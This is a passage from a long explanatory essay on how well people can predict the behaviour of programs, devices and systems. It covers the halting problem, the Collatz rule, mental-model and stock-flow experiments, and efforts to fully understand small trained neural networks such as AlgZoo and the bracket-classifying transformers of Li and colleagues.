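The two lines starting with `while True` loop forever. A program is a piece of text, so `contrary` can take its own text as input. If `halts` predicts that `contrary` will stop on that input, `contrary` enters the endless loop. If `halts` predicts that it will run forever, `contrary` stops at once. The prediction is wrong either way, so nobody can write a `halts` that is always right. Running the program and waiting doesn't solve the problem, because a program that is still running after a week might stop the next day.

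In 1953 the American logician Henry Gordon Rice published a much broader result. Rice's theorem concerns properties of the outputs a program gives for each input, such as sorting every list correctly. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no method can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property. The sorting example shows why. For any program P and input x, one can write a new program that runs P on x, ignores the result, and then sorts the list it was given with quicksort. The new program sorts every list if P stops on x, and otherwise never returns anything. A perfect checker for sorting programs would therefore solve the halting problem.

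Rice's theorem doesn't cover running time, since programs such as quicksort and heapsort compute the same thing at different speeds. But a similar argument shows that no method can always tell whether a program's running time grows faster than n², where n is the length of its input list. For any program P and input x, we can write a program that runs P on x for n steps, then wastes another n³ steps if P has stopped by then. Its running time grows faster than n² exactly when P stops on x, so a method that could always detect such growth would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

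These theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but most people need much less than that. For example, quicksort stops on every list because each pile leaves out the pivot and so is shorter than the list it came from. Binary search stops because each pass removes at least one item from the range. A checking tool can also avoid Turing's contradiction by sometimes returning "don't know".

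The proofs also assume unlimited memory. A computer with b bits of memory has only 2ᵇ possible states, and a program that gets no outside input will repeat itself forever if it enters the same state twice. A checker could in principle determine whether the program ever stops by running it for 2ᵇ steps, but for a single kilobyte of memory that is about 10²⁴⁶⁶ steps, far too many to run in practice.

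Neither theorem can explain why Bentley's programmers misjudged their binary searches, or why people mispredict a few lines of C, because ordinary proof methods are enough to establish what those programs do.

### A one-line rule

Some short programs resist analysis anyway. The best-known example is a rule named after the German mathematician Lothar Collatz: halve a number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add one. In Python it fits in one line:

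```
n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 * n + 1
```

Starting from 6, repeating the rule gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Other starting numbers take very different paths.

| Start | Steps to reach 1 | Highest number on the way |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 10 | 40 |
| 27 | 111 | 9,232 |
| 28 | 18 | 52 |

A rough calculation suggests why numbers tend to come down. Tripling an odd number and adding one always gives an even number. About half of these even numbers can be halved only once before the result is odd, a quarter twice, an eighth three times, and so on, which averages out at two halvings. Each odd number is therefore about 3/4 of the previous one on average. At that rate, a number the size of 27 needs about 11.5 rounds of three steps each, or 34 steps, but 27 actually takes more than three times as many.

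The calculation describes typical numbers, as the average for quicksort describes typical lists. It can't rule out a rare number that climbs for ever or enters a loop that doesn't include 1. Computers have checked every starting number up to at least 2⁶⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁰) and found no exception, but nobody has proved that there is none. The British mathematician John Conway showed in 1972 that for a wider family of rules of this type, no general method can decide which starting numbers reach 1. It may still be possible to prove that every starting number reaches 1 under the original rule.

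On Reid and Vempala's scale, a child who can multiply by three would pass the first two levels for this rule, and a beginner in programming would pass the third. One question at the fourth level is to find a starting number that never reaches 1 or show that none exists, and professional mathematicians have failed to do either for decades. The length of a program is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to predict.

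### Learning how a device works inside

Few engineers have to predict anything like the Collatz rule. Most work with systems whose parts have particular functions, and learning how such parts are connected can help people use a system. Kieras and Bovair give experimental evidence for this in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (technical report, 1983; journal article, 1984). They noted two strong and opposite intuitions. It seems obvious that knowing how a device works helps people use it, but nearly everyone can make a phone call without knowing how the telephone network works.

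Their device was a panel with a power switch, a three-position selector, two buttons and four indicator lights. The aim was to make one of the lights flash. Forty people learned ten procedures, two for normal conditions and eight for faults. Half of them, chosen at random, first studied a diagram and a description that presented the panel as the weapon control of the starship in *Star Trek*. In this description, power flows from the ship to an energy booster and then to two accumulators, which store it. The selector determines which accumulator can feed the weapon, called the "phaser bank". This group had to answer every question in a quiz about the diagram correctly before continuing. The other half learned the procedures by rote.

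| | With the diagram | By rote |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct responses over three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Use of a possible shortcut, a week later | 48% | 16% |

The shortcuts are the best evidence of prediction, because nobody had taught people to take them. Some procedures included steps that the lights had already shown to be useless, and people who knew the diagram were much more likely to skip these steps.

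However, people spent an average of 1,141 seconds acquiring this knowledge, more than the roughly 760 seconds it saved them over the ten procedures. The saving in training time was significant for only three procedures. Two of these were the first in which an accumulator had failed, and the rote group took two to three times as long to learn them.

In one fault situation, the diagram hardly helped. The selector was on the main accumulator and that accumulator's light was on, so it was working and charged, but pressing its button did nothing. The phaser bank therefore had to be broken, and trying the other accumulator was pointless because it feeds the same bank. Yet 80% of the people who had studied the diagram tried it anyway, compared with 90% of the rote group. A week later, two of 18 people with the diagram handled this fault correctly, against four of 19 without it. Kieras and Bovair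 think people had merged the fault procedures into one rule, to try both accumulators before giving up. People can follow a remembered rule like this instead of reasoning, even when they have all the facts they need to infer the right answer.

In a second experiment, ten other people had to discover the procedures themselves. The five who knew the diagram took an average of 7.4 actions to fire from the main accumulator, where the minimum is seven. Four of the five who didn't know it found the other route first. It took them 26 actions, where the minimum is five. Some people in this group suspected tricks ("You guys are changing the rules"). By their last round, though, both groups needed about eight actions per fault. Trial and error works on a panel with so few settings, but it would not find the one list in billions that crashes a sorting routine.

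*A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) tested which part of the explanation had helped. Thirty people had to discover how to operate the panel after studying different material. Those who learned which control lay on which path between the components needed 6.3 actions on average, whether or not the material mentioned *Star Trek*. Those who got no explanation needed 24.3. A group that studied the weapon's invented physics, including matter-antimatter reactions and "energon rings", but nothing about the controls, needed 17.7. This was not a significant improvement over no explanation, but each of these two groups had only five people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

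Kieras also wrote a computer program that could work out the procedures from only the connections and some general rules about how power flows, so that information was enough for the task. Kieras and Bovair had already concluded that knowing how a device works helps if people can use that knowledge to infer what to do, and that the knowledge can be "very superficial and incomplete". Someone could therefore know a lot of correct theory about a system and still be unable to predict what happens when they press a button.

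### People entering and leaving a shop

On the panel, power either reaches a component or doesn't, and a person can follow its path with a finger. People do much worse with quantities that build up over time. Researchers call such a quantity a stock, and its flows are the rates at which it fills and empties. The water in a bathtub is a stock, with an inflow from the tap and an outflow through the drain. The stock rises when the inflow is greater than the outflow and falls when the inflow is smaller.

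*Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2008) tested whether people can use this rule. One of its tasks gives how many people enter and how many leave a department store in each of 12 minutes. The first three columns below come from the task, and the other two show the running total a participant could calculate.

| Minute | Enter | Leave | Change | Total change since the start |
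|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | +6 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +7 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | +2 | +9 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +10 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 | +2 | +12 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 | +12 |
| 8 | 7 | 9 | −2 | +10 |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | −9 | +1 |
| 10 | 7 | 11 | −4 | −3 |
| 11 | 10 | 15 | −5 | −8 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | −4 | −12 |

The store is fullest in minutes 6 and 7 and emptiest at the end. Finding the peak doesn't require a running total, because more people enter than leave until minute 6 and more leave than enter from minute 8, so the peak must lie between. The table doesn't give the number of people in the store at the start, but that number doesn't affect when the store is fullest or emptiest. If the store started with 50 people, it had 62 at its peak and 38 at the end, and if it started with 500, it had 512 and 488 in the same minutes.

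Cronin and colleagues gave a 30-minute version, drawn as a graph, to 173 graduate students at the start of a course at MIT. All had studied calculus. About 95% could say when the most people entered and when the most left, so they could read the graph. Only 44% could say when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest. The most common error, in about 30% of the answers to each of these last two questions, was to choose the minute when the number of people in the store was rising or falling fastest (minutes 2 and 9 in the table above). Another 17% thought it was impossible to determine when the store was fullest, and 25% when it was emptiest.

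Cronin and colleagues call the common error the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows. The error can matter outside the laboratory, for example in judging government debt, which keeps growing when the deficit shrinks because even a small deficit adds to it.

MIT students in a later year who got the short version as a table instead of a graph, and needed only to add and subtract, did little better. Of them, 54% found the fullest minute and 45% the emptiest. A more familiar setting made no clear difference either. Cronin and colleagues presented the 30-minute data to 47 other students as people in a store, water in a bathtub or the distance between two cars. Only about a quarter answered the questions about the stock correctly, and the three groups did not differ significantly. In an earlier study by Linda Booth Sweeney and John Sterman (2000),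 which Cronin and colleagues describe, fewer than half of a group of graduate students could sketch the water level in a bathtub from simple graphs of its flows.

Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain it either. Cronin and colleagues told 32 undergraduates they could leave as soon as all their answers were right, but otherwise had to stay for an hour. Only five got the fullest minute right on their first attempt. After learning they were wrong, four of the other 27 got it right on their second. Just over 80% had succeeded by the sixth attempt, and the rest never did. Some of those who succeeded late may have done so just by eliminating the other minutes.

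Success rates ranged from 16% among these students to 56% among all the MIT students who did the short version. The groups differed in training and got different graphs, so the figures don't give a rate for educated adults in general. But even 56% is low for a task that needs only addition.

The students had all the information about the store that they needed, so these results seem to contradict those from the panel. But Kieras and Bovair had made people study the connections until they could answer every question about them, whereas the MIT students answered before their course had taught them about stocks. People using the panel could also see their mistakes immediately, because nothing flashed if they chose the wrong control, while a wrong answer about the store looks much like a right one.

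Quicksort's slowness on sorted lists builds up in a similar way. The first stage makes the same number of comparisons as it would on any other list of that length, so someone who looks at one stage at a time could easily miss the problem.

### Overrating one's own understanding

People may also believe they know how something works when they don't. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the same effect, describes their procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then used it to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step caused the next. They also answered a question that required knowledge of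 the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

The ratings fell after people tried to explain. The overestimation was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta, which suggests that the drop was not just the effect of a difficult writing task. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, likewise note that adults judge their knowledge of procedures, stories and facts much more accurately than their knowledge of mechanisms, and studied the illusion in young schoolchildren. Researchers have since reported it in children and in experts as well as novices.

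One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" They want instructions, not an account of radio waves. A developer who has called a sorting routine hundreds of times could confuse the two in the same way and feel that they understand quicksort.

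Another possible cause is that people count knowledge they could get from elsewhere as their own. Keil (2003) argues in *Folkscience* that people have only skeletal ideas of how most things work and fill them in by relying on others who know more. This reliance is often sensible, as when developers trust a library's interface. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* conjectures that search engines and AI could strengthen the illusion by making answers easy to get.

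A fall in someone's rating shows only that they changed their mind. The new rating may still be too high, or may now be too low. Participants also had to explain everyday objects from memory, without a diagram or the object itself, so they were in a worse position than an engineer with the code open.

Writing an explanation, which anyone can do in a few minutes, may not cure overconfidence. Bentley's programmers wrote out every step of binary search and still didn't notice their errors. Writing an explanation probably exposes a missing step much better than a wrong one.

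### Studying a microprocessor like a brain

Complete and accurate knowledge of a structure can be of little use if it is at the wrong level of detail. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate each of its transistors, which are tiny electronic switches. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. Engineers know how the chip works, so they could check whether the methods gave the right answer.

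One method imitated the study of brain damage. Jonas and Kording disabled each of the 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected only one or two games. Transistors do small general jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, so a fault can stop just one of the three games if the other two don't need that operation when they start. A neuroscientist might mistakenly conclude that some of these transistors were responsible for *Donkey Kong*, even though the same faults would also stop many other programs.

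Other methods gave similar results. The activity of some transistors tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as the activity of some brain cells tracks features of an image, but those transistors had no direct role in setting the brightness. A statistical method for finding shared patterns of activity picked out some real signals, including the clock signal that synchronises the chip's parts. None of the methods revealed how the chip is organised into circuits that store numbers, circuits that do arithmetic, and circuits that decode each instruction and direct the others.

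A chip is, however, a poor stand-in for a brain, as Jonas and Kording acknowledge, because brains are slower and noisier, and far more of their parts work at the same time. Games are also complicated behaviours to study. An experimenter who could run their own short programs, such as one that adds two numbers and stops, would probably have learned much more from disabling transistors. And the failure of these methods doesn't show that every method would fail, since engineers can trace the same wiring and identify the circuits that do arithmetic.

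The simulation ran the games, so it predicted the chip's behaviour very well. Jonas and Kording could therefore say what the chip would do on any input they had time to run, even though their methods did not explain how the chip worked. By contrast, a programmer can predict what a short program will do from the chip's manual, which describes 56 kinds of instruction and hardly mentions transistors, but the manual would not help predict the effect of a broken transistor.

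### When structure is enough

Anyone with a faithful copy of a system can always predict what it will do on a particular input by running the copy, if there is time. Predicting what it will do on inputs nobody has run requires an argument, and the evidence suggests that finding one depends on several conditions.

Knowing how a system is built helps a person predict its behaviour only if the knowledge covers the parts and connections that matter for the question. The people who had learned which controls lay on which path could operate the panel almost at once, while those who had learned the physics couldn't. The relevant facts may also lie outside what people think of as the system, as the size of the computer's integers did in Bentley's proof.

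Predicting behaviour from those facts also requires a chain of reasoning short enough to work through. For the panel, this means following two or three steps along a diagram. For binary search, it means reasoning from the loop's invariant. Nobody has found a comparable method for the Collatz rule, so people can only run it or describe what usually happens.

Finally, the person has to recognise which argument applies. The students knew how to add and subtract, but many looked at the fastest flow instead of the total. Most people who knew the panel's diagram tried the second accumulator, although the diagram showed this was pointless. Feedback can correct mistakes like these, but only when the system has few possible states or failures are common.

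These conditions are less certain than the result of any one experiment, because they come from comparing experiments that differ in participants, tasks and decades. A direct test would change one condition at a time. For example, researchers could quiz half of a class on the rule for stocks until everyone in that half got it right, then give the whole class the store's figures.

People can often use a device without knowing how it works. Kieras and Bovair argued that this knowledge has little value once someone has practised the procedures well, and that the workings of a very complex system may be too complicated to be worth learning. They thought the knowledge is useful when a device is new, when something has broken, or when someone wants to use the device for a new purpose or find a more efficient method.

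## Small neural networks that researchers have tried to understand completely

A very small neural network ought to be easy to predict, because its whole structure is a short list of numbers and all it does is multiply, add and compare. But its algorithm comes from a training program, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights in whatever direction reduces the errors on a set of examples. Tony Hoare chose the algorithm in quicksort, and whoever types it in can name each variable after what it holds. In a trained network every weight is visible, but no programmer chose the algorithm or had a reason for any particular weight.

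Chris Olah, an AI researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, likens a network's neurons to the variables in a program and its weights to the code. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), he points out that people train networks for tasks that nobody knows how to program directly, such as classifying images. Someone who studies such a network therefore has to work out both how the task can be done at all and how this network does it.

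The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of neural networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on tasks that a beginner could program. The center, which researches AI safety, has most closely studied one family of networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. The largest network in the collection that the researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 weights.

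### What counts as a full explanation

For the Alignment Research Center, explaining why a network performs well means producing a mechanistic estimate, which is deduced from the network's structure without running it on samples. Such an estimate can be very crude. For example, if a network has to choose one of ten positions, someone who hasn't looked at the weights could estimate its accuracy at 10%. The researchers judge these estimates in two ways.

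One way to judge a mechanistic estimate is to compare its error with the computing it needs. The alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers. For a network that is right 95% of the time, 10,000 runs typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, and halving that error takes four times as many runs. A good mechanistic estimate should be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing. The researchers conjecture that some procedure can always achieve this if given suitable advice about the network.

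The other way, surprise accounting, measures coincidence in bits. An event with probability 1 in 2ᵏ has k bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads has one bit. The total for an explanation includes the surprise of every check that could have come out otherwise, plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy once the explanation is known. The researchers consider a network fully understood when this total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it, which is roughly how much training narrowed down the possible weights. Under this rule, a huge list of separately checked cases fails as an explanation, even if every item is true.

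### Ten weights and two numbers

The simplest network the researchers discuss takes two numbers and must identify the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. It has two neurons, A and B, and ten weights. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero.

The easiest version to follow is one that the researchers built by hand, in which every weight is 1 or −1. If the first number is x and the second is y, then after the first step A holds x if x is positive, B holds −x if x is negative, and each otherwise holds 0, so A − B is always x. After the second step, A holds y − x if y is larger, B holds x − y if x is larger, and each otherwise holds 0. The network gives the first position a score of A − B, which is now y − x, and the second position a score of x − y. For 3 and 5, A is 2 and B is 0, so the scores are 2 and −2, and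 the network correctly picks the first position.

The trained network has the same pattern of plus and minus signs but less tidy weights. The second position's score minus the first's always has the form ax − by, where a and b are positive. The values of a and b depend on the signs and relative sizes of x and y, which determine which neurons output zero. There are six cases, and when each pair of numbers is plotted as a point on a plane, each case is a wedge with its tip at the origin. In four of the wedges, checking whether a or b is larger is enough to prove that the network always answers correctly.

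The other two wedges contain the line x = y, where the right answer changes. The network would make no mistakes there if a and b were equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹). So the network switches its answer at a line tilted very slightly away from x = y. It can get a pair such as 1 and 1.0002 wrong, but not 1 and 1.01.

The tilt determines the error rate. A slope that is off by 1/2,048 turns the line by about half that, 1/4,096 of a radian. This happens on both sides of the origin, so the wrong answers cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of the circle's 2π. The researchers draw the numbers from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve centred on zero), so the points are equally likely to lie in any direction. The network should therefore make one mistake in 2π × 2,048, or about 13,000, pairs, which is very close to the rate they measured. This deduction took a handful of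 calculations, whereas estimating the accuracy as closely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

The surprise totals about 40 bits. Of these, 14 come from checking the signs of all ten weights and whether four of them were larger or smaller than 1. Another 4 come from comparing a with b in four wedges, and 22 come from finding them equal to one part in 2¹¹ in the other two. The researchers think this plausibly matches the optimisation that training did, since training probably had to make a and b nearly equal. They didn't measure that optimisation, so their claim to full understanding is partly a judgement, but their prediction of the error rate doesn't depend on that judgement. They have also passed the fourth level of Reid and Vempala's scale, because they can name the inputs on which the network fails.

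### From three numbers to ten

The next network has 4 neurons and 32 weights, reads three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. It already has too many cases for a complete list to count as an explanation. The researchers grouped many cases together using approximate symmetries, which are parts of the network that do nearly the same thing. Their method of estimating the network's accuracy was roughly as efficient as sampling. They think they more or less understand the network, though they are less sure than with the first one. They also built an improved version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time and makes about 150 times fewer errors.

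The third network reads ten numbers. It has 16 neurons and 432 weights, and its accuracy is 95.3%. Sixteen neurons that can each be on or off at ten steps have 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, a number with 49 digits. Most of these can never occur, but the rest are still far too many to check one by one, so the researchers looked for groups of neurons with a recognisable function.

They found that two neurons, numbers 2 and 4, receive almost nothing from the rest. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of the pair's previous values. Neuron 4 takes the new number minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative. On the five numbers used earlier for quicksort, an exact version of the pair would do this:

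| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The sum is always the largest number so far, or zero if all of them have been negative. One can prove this invariant for lists of any length in the same way as a loop invariant. Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeded the previous maximum.

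Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the gap between the latest number and the largest so far. Neurons 6 and 1 hold the same gap, except that one leaves out the second-latest number and the other leaves out the third-latest. Leaving out a number is useful for this task because the second-largest number is the lowest maximum that leaving out one number can give. In the list above, leaving out the 5 gives a maximum of 4, while leaving out any other number gives 5.

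The researchers developed this idea into their own 22-neuron network, which computes all ten such maximums and is right 99% of the time. It makes about a fifth as many errors as the trained network, but it is larger, with 726 weights by the same count. So they know an algorithm for the task and can express it in neurons and weights, but they still can't explain the trained network. Most of its other 11 neurons have denser connections, and the researchers haven't matched most of its neurons to neurons in the hand-built version. Their descriptions of the five neurons are only approximate, and they haven't worked out how the small discrepancies affect the answers.

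A programmer could make the same mistake about ordinary code by assuming that a routine called `sort` uses the method they know. But a programmer who reads the code can usually recognise the method. The researchers examined the network and recognised part of a method, but couldn't tell how much of the network's success came from that part.

Sampling 10,000 runs of the network takes about 29 million multiplications (about 2,900 per run), which a laptop can do in well under a second. This is enough to measure how the network usually performs, without a theory of how it works. But 10,000 runs will probably miss a failure that happens once in a million runs, and the Alignment Research Center wants mechanistic estimates mainly for such rare events.

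### Writing the weights by hand

Olah described a different standard in the interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that researchers understood some parts of networks well enough to start with all the weights at zero, write in new ones by hand, and get the same function. They could then put the handwritten part into the original network in place of the trained one.

One of Olah's examples is a part of an image classifier that detects dogs' heads. It has two pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. A later neuron combines them and responds to a head facing either way. Olah called the algorithm elegant, and a person can follow it from a description.

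The hand-built network for ten numbers doesn't meet this standard as an explanation of the trained network, even though people wrote every weight in it. The researchers haven't matched most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one, so they can't swap hand-built parts into the trained network piece by piece. Neurons 2 and 4 come much closer to the standard, since anyone could write that pair's weights from the rule above.

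In 2021 Olah said that the largest circuit he and his colleagues had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters. The figure of 32 from five years later is based on a different standard of understanding, so it doesn't mean that the field has gone backwards. Olah was talking about part of a larger network that does a job a person can describe, while the researchers behind AlgZoo want to deduce how often a whole network is right. Whether developers understood quicksort also depended on the standard.

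Both standards are incomplete. A handwritten chunk that works on every test image could still differ from the original on some unusual image, just as a textbook binary search can pass every test on short lists but fail on very long ones. A mechanistic estimate is a single number, and it could be accurate about how often a network fails without explaining why the network gave a particular answer.

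In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center describes an explanation of a network written in a formal language for an algorithm to read. The center accepts that this explanation may be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm could then predict the network's behaviour from its structure without anyone understanding the network, whereas in programming, prediction and understanding usually go together.

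### Attempts since January 2026

AlgZoo ends with a challenge to find a method that estimates the accuracy of the 432-weight network as efficiently as sampling does. Since a method can estimate one network's accuracy correctly by luck, the researchers suggest testing it on many copies of the network with slightly altered weights. They would consider success a major breakthrough.

Nobody seems to have published a complete answer yet. Martin Keane, a reader on LessWrong, made some progress. He found that the network is always right if all the numbers except the largest two are set to zero, which suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the other eight. Disabling almost any neuron badly reduced its accuracy, so few of them are unused. He also noticed that once the neurons that are on at each step are known, the calculation reduces to ordinary linear algebra. However, he called his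 account lengthy and said it involved a fair amount of hand-waving. It also relied on watching the network run, whereas a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce the same patterns from the weights.

The center's own progress has been on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output, over random inputs, of networks with random weights. Suppose a neuron receives two independent inputs from a standard normal distribution, with weights 0.6 and 0.8. Their weighted sum has a variance of 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so it too follows the standard normal distribution. If the neuron replaces negative sums with zero, we can calculate without running it that its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

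Wu and colleagues carry such descriptions forward from layer to layer. They track each neuron's average, how pairs of neurons vary together and, for more precision, how the values depart from a bell curve. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their best methods beat sampling across a very wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and their advantage was greatest for rare events.

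These networks have about 330,000 weights, more than 700 times as many as the one that reads ten numbers, so size alone doesn't make a network hard to predict. Wide random networks are probably easier to predict because each neuron adds up many small, unrelated contributions, and such sums behave regularly. Training makes the contributions related. Neurons 2 and 4 work only because their weights fit each other, and a calculation that treated those weights as unrelated would give the wrong result.

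The methods also break down as networks get deeper, according to AIcrowd, which ran a contest with the center to improve them. The contest used random networks with eight hidden layers and offered $100,000 in prizes. The organisers' ultimate goal is to handle trained networks, which they call "remarkably hard". Entrants could use sampling, mathematics or a mixture. In *predicting a network without running*, the blogger jamesrahenry, who entered the contest, reviewed the methods published after the first phase and concluded that mathematics alone wasn't enough. Most of the leading entrants hadn't published theirs, though, so this may not be true of the best methods.

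### Predicting which of two rules a network has learned

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether researchers can tell from a network's internals which of two rules it will apply when both rules fit all its training data but disagree on other inputs. The networks were larger, but this question is easier than estimating a network's accuracy to a fraction of a percent.

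Researchers trained 270 small transformers, the type of network that current language models use, to classify sequences of brackets as true or false. The networks had between 53,000 and 153,000 parameters. Under the counting rule, a sequence is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

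| Sequence | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | True | True | Training |
| `()))` | False | False | Training |
| `())(` | True | False | Only in the later test |

Sequences like the last one are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning they are of a kind that did not occur in training. All 270 networks were right at least 99% of the time on new sequences of the kinds they had trained on, but they disagreed widely on 1,000 out-of-distribution sequences. Sixty-six networks followed the counting rule every time. Twenty-eight followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time, but only three of those followed it every time.

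Eighteen networks instead answered "true" on unfamiliar sequences if the first bracket was an opening one and "false" otherwise. They can't have been using this rule on familiar sequences, where it would be right only about 75% of the time, so no test on those sequences would have revealed it. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from an early stage of training and that the networks learned to suppress it only for the kinds of sequence they were trained on.

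Li and colleagues based their predictions on the networks' attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between positions. Each head divides its attention among the brackets, and researchers can measure the proportions while the network runs. In `()))`, closing brackets outnumber opening brackets from the third position on, so the third and fourth positions violate the nesting rule. Some heads consistently gave the violating positions either more attention than all the others or less. Li and colleagues counted a head as tracking the rule if it separated the two kinds of position in this way on at least 80% of the familiar sequences that contained both.

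None of the one-layer networks had such a head, and none learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head went on to apply the rule to most of the unfamiliar sequences. But only 68% of the networks that mostly applied the rule had such a head, so using it as a predictor missed the rest.

A forecast is useful only if it beats the obvious guess, which here is based on how the network was trained. Li and colleagues scored both by how likely they were to rank a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

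| Basis of the prediction | Other networks trained with the same settings are known | Settings are new |
|---|---|---|
| A head that tracks the rule | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings, such as the number of layers | 0.95 | 0.54 |

So if researchers have already tested other networks made in the same way, they can predict a network's behaviour better from its settings than from its insides. Looking inside helps when the settings are new, but even then it is far from reliable. The general statistics, which don't involve the nesting rule, did as well as the attention heads that Li and colleagues had chosen because people could understand them.

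The researchers repeated the test on 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. In the training examples, the first auxiliary verb and the main clause's auxiliary were the same word, so a model could move either one to the front. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" This time, the sign used to predict a model's rule was an attention head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule, not far above the roughly 67% of all 79 models that the published rates imply. The comparison with the 20 models that lacked the head is more informative, since only about 40% of them followed the rule.

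### When a good sign is not the cause

The networks may use these heads to apply the nesting rule. Researchers usually test such a claim by disabling the part in question, as Jonas and Kording did with the transistors of a microprocessor. Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier positions, which erases the patterns but leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

The result depended on the type of head. Some heads always favour the violating positions. Erasing the patterns weakened the nesting rule in networks whose heads did this on the unfamiliar sequences, as one would expect. Other heads favour the violating positions only if the sequence also ends in violation, and otherwise favour the rest. In `())(`, such a head attends to every bracket except the one that breaks the rule. Networks with these heads were also more likely to follow the nesting rule, but they followed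 it more closely after the patterns were erased. Li and colleagues infer that these heads interfere with the nesting rule, even though their presence is a sign that a network follows it.

The most striking claim, that a sign of a rule can work against it, holds for heads that Li and colleagues sorted by their behaviour on unfamiliar sequences. When they sorted the heads by behaviour on familiar sequences, which is all a forecaster would have, erasing the patterns tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. The two ways of sorting differ because heads don't always keep their roles. On unfamiliar sequences, 23% of the heads that had tracked the rule stopped doing so reliably, and 25% of the heads of the second type switched to consistently favouring the violating positions.

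The language models give simpler evidence that part of a model can help predict its behaviour without causing it. Disabling the predictive heads changed how often the models followed the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point on average, and their accuracy on familiar sentences remained perfect.

This is common outside computing. People with red hair respond differently to some painkillers, and a doctor can use that fact without believing that hair colour affects pain. In a network, training might produce a head as a by-product of learning a rule, and the head would then be a sign of the rule without helping to carry it out. Li and colleagues suggest this as one possible explanation for the second type of head. The other is that these heads help with familiar sequences but malfunction on unfamiliar ones.

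The experiment also casts doubt on whether causal tests can predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Erasing the attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar bracket sequences by only 0.6% on average, which on its own would suggest that the patterns hardly matter. The effects on unfamiliar sequences were substantial, and they were only weakly correlated with the effects on familiar ones across networks (a correlation of 0.24). Li and colleagues add that explanations built on causal tests often fail to carry over to new settings. One of their examples is *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), by Stander and others, which studies networks trained to combine operations such as rearrangements of a list. AlgZoo lists modular addition and group operations among the few tasks for which people have attempted a full explanation of a network.

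Prediction from signs has its own weakness, because someone must first learn which signs to trust. Li and colleagues knew which heads were reliable because they checked them against a large population of similar networks whose behaviour on the unfamiliar sequences they had already recorded. An engineer with one large network of a new kind has no such population, and may not know in advance which two rules to tell apart. Li and colleagues describe the split between prediction and cause in the bracket networks as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

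## Large language models and the comparison with programmers

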